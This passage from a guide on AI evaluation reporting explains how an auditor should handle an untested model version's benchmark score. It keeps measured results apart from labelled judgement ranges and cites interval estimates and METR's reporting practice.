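"We have not tested version 2, and we have no results from which to estimate its score. We cannot treat version 1's score as a minimum for version 2. If the developer gives us access, we can run 50 of the 200 tasks within two days."

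The warning about a minimum is necessary because many readers will assume that a newer version is at least as good. It often is, but further training can make a model worse at particular tasks or more likely to refuse them, and version 2 may work less well with harness 1. Even a small change can move a score in a surprising direction. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, although one might expect safeguards to lower a model's score on tests of dangerous knowledge.

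The regulator could accept the offer to run 50 tasks. If the score were near 58%, its 95% interval would extend about 14 points either way. That would be imprecise but enough to distinguish a model that solves 30% of the tasks from one that solves 80%.

The auditor should avoid writing "we found no evidence that version 2 can solve these tasks", which is true but suggests that someone looked for evidence. In a table of results, the auditor should write "not tested" in the cell for version 2, because readers would mistake a zero for a failure and a copy of version 1's 58% for a measurement of version 2.

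If published scores existed for version 2 on other benchmarks, the auditor could use a method such as BenchPress to estimate the missing score from them, and report the estimate with the method's typical error.

### Does refusing to extrapolate help anyone?

The regulator may object that this answer is no use, because the developer has already released version 2 and the regulator has to decide this week whether hospitals may use it. If the auditor gives no number, the regulator will have to guess or ask the developer, who has an interest in the answer. The auditor has at least tested version 1 and knows where it failed, so the auditor's guess is probably better than the regulator's.

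This is a good argument for giving the regulator a judgement, but not for presenting it as a result. The auditor can write a separate section, labelled as judgement, that gives a range, the grounds for it and what would change the auditor's mind. For example:

"In our judgement, version 2 would probably solve between 40% and 85% of these tasks. We base this on our experience with similar updates and on the developer's statement, which we have not verified, that it changed little in training. A new harness or longer training would make us less confident."

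The range an auditor gives for an estimated score has to be wide. In Park and colleagues' test, human experts working from written descriptions were off by almost 20 points on average. An auditor who has tested the previous version may do better, but would need strong grounds for a range of only 5 points either way.

For Sol, METR gave its judgement about risk, and its reasons, separately from the three time horizons. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR included a section on the ways it could be wrong. It also disclosed that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months, so readers could see how short its track record was.

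People sometimes repeat a number without the label that qualifies it. For example, news reports on GPT-6 Astra gave the scores from OpenAI's launch table but left out the footnote about Astra's different setup. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping judgements out of the results table and by giving a range without a midpoint. If the decision depends on a threshold, it may be better to report only how likely the model is to pass it.

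Sometimes the auditor's judgement is too imprecise to help. If the regulator requires a score of at least 60% and the auditor estimates that version 2 would score between 40% and 85%, version 2 could pass or fail. The auditor can then suggest a decision that doesn't depend on the missing score, such as keeping hospitals on version 1 until someone has run the 50 tasks on version 2.
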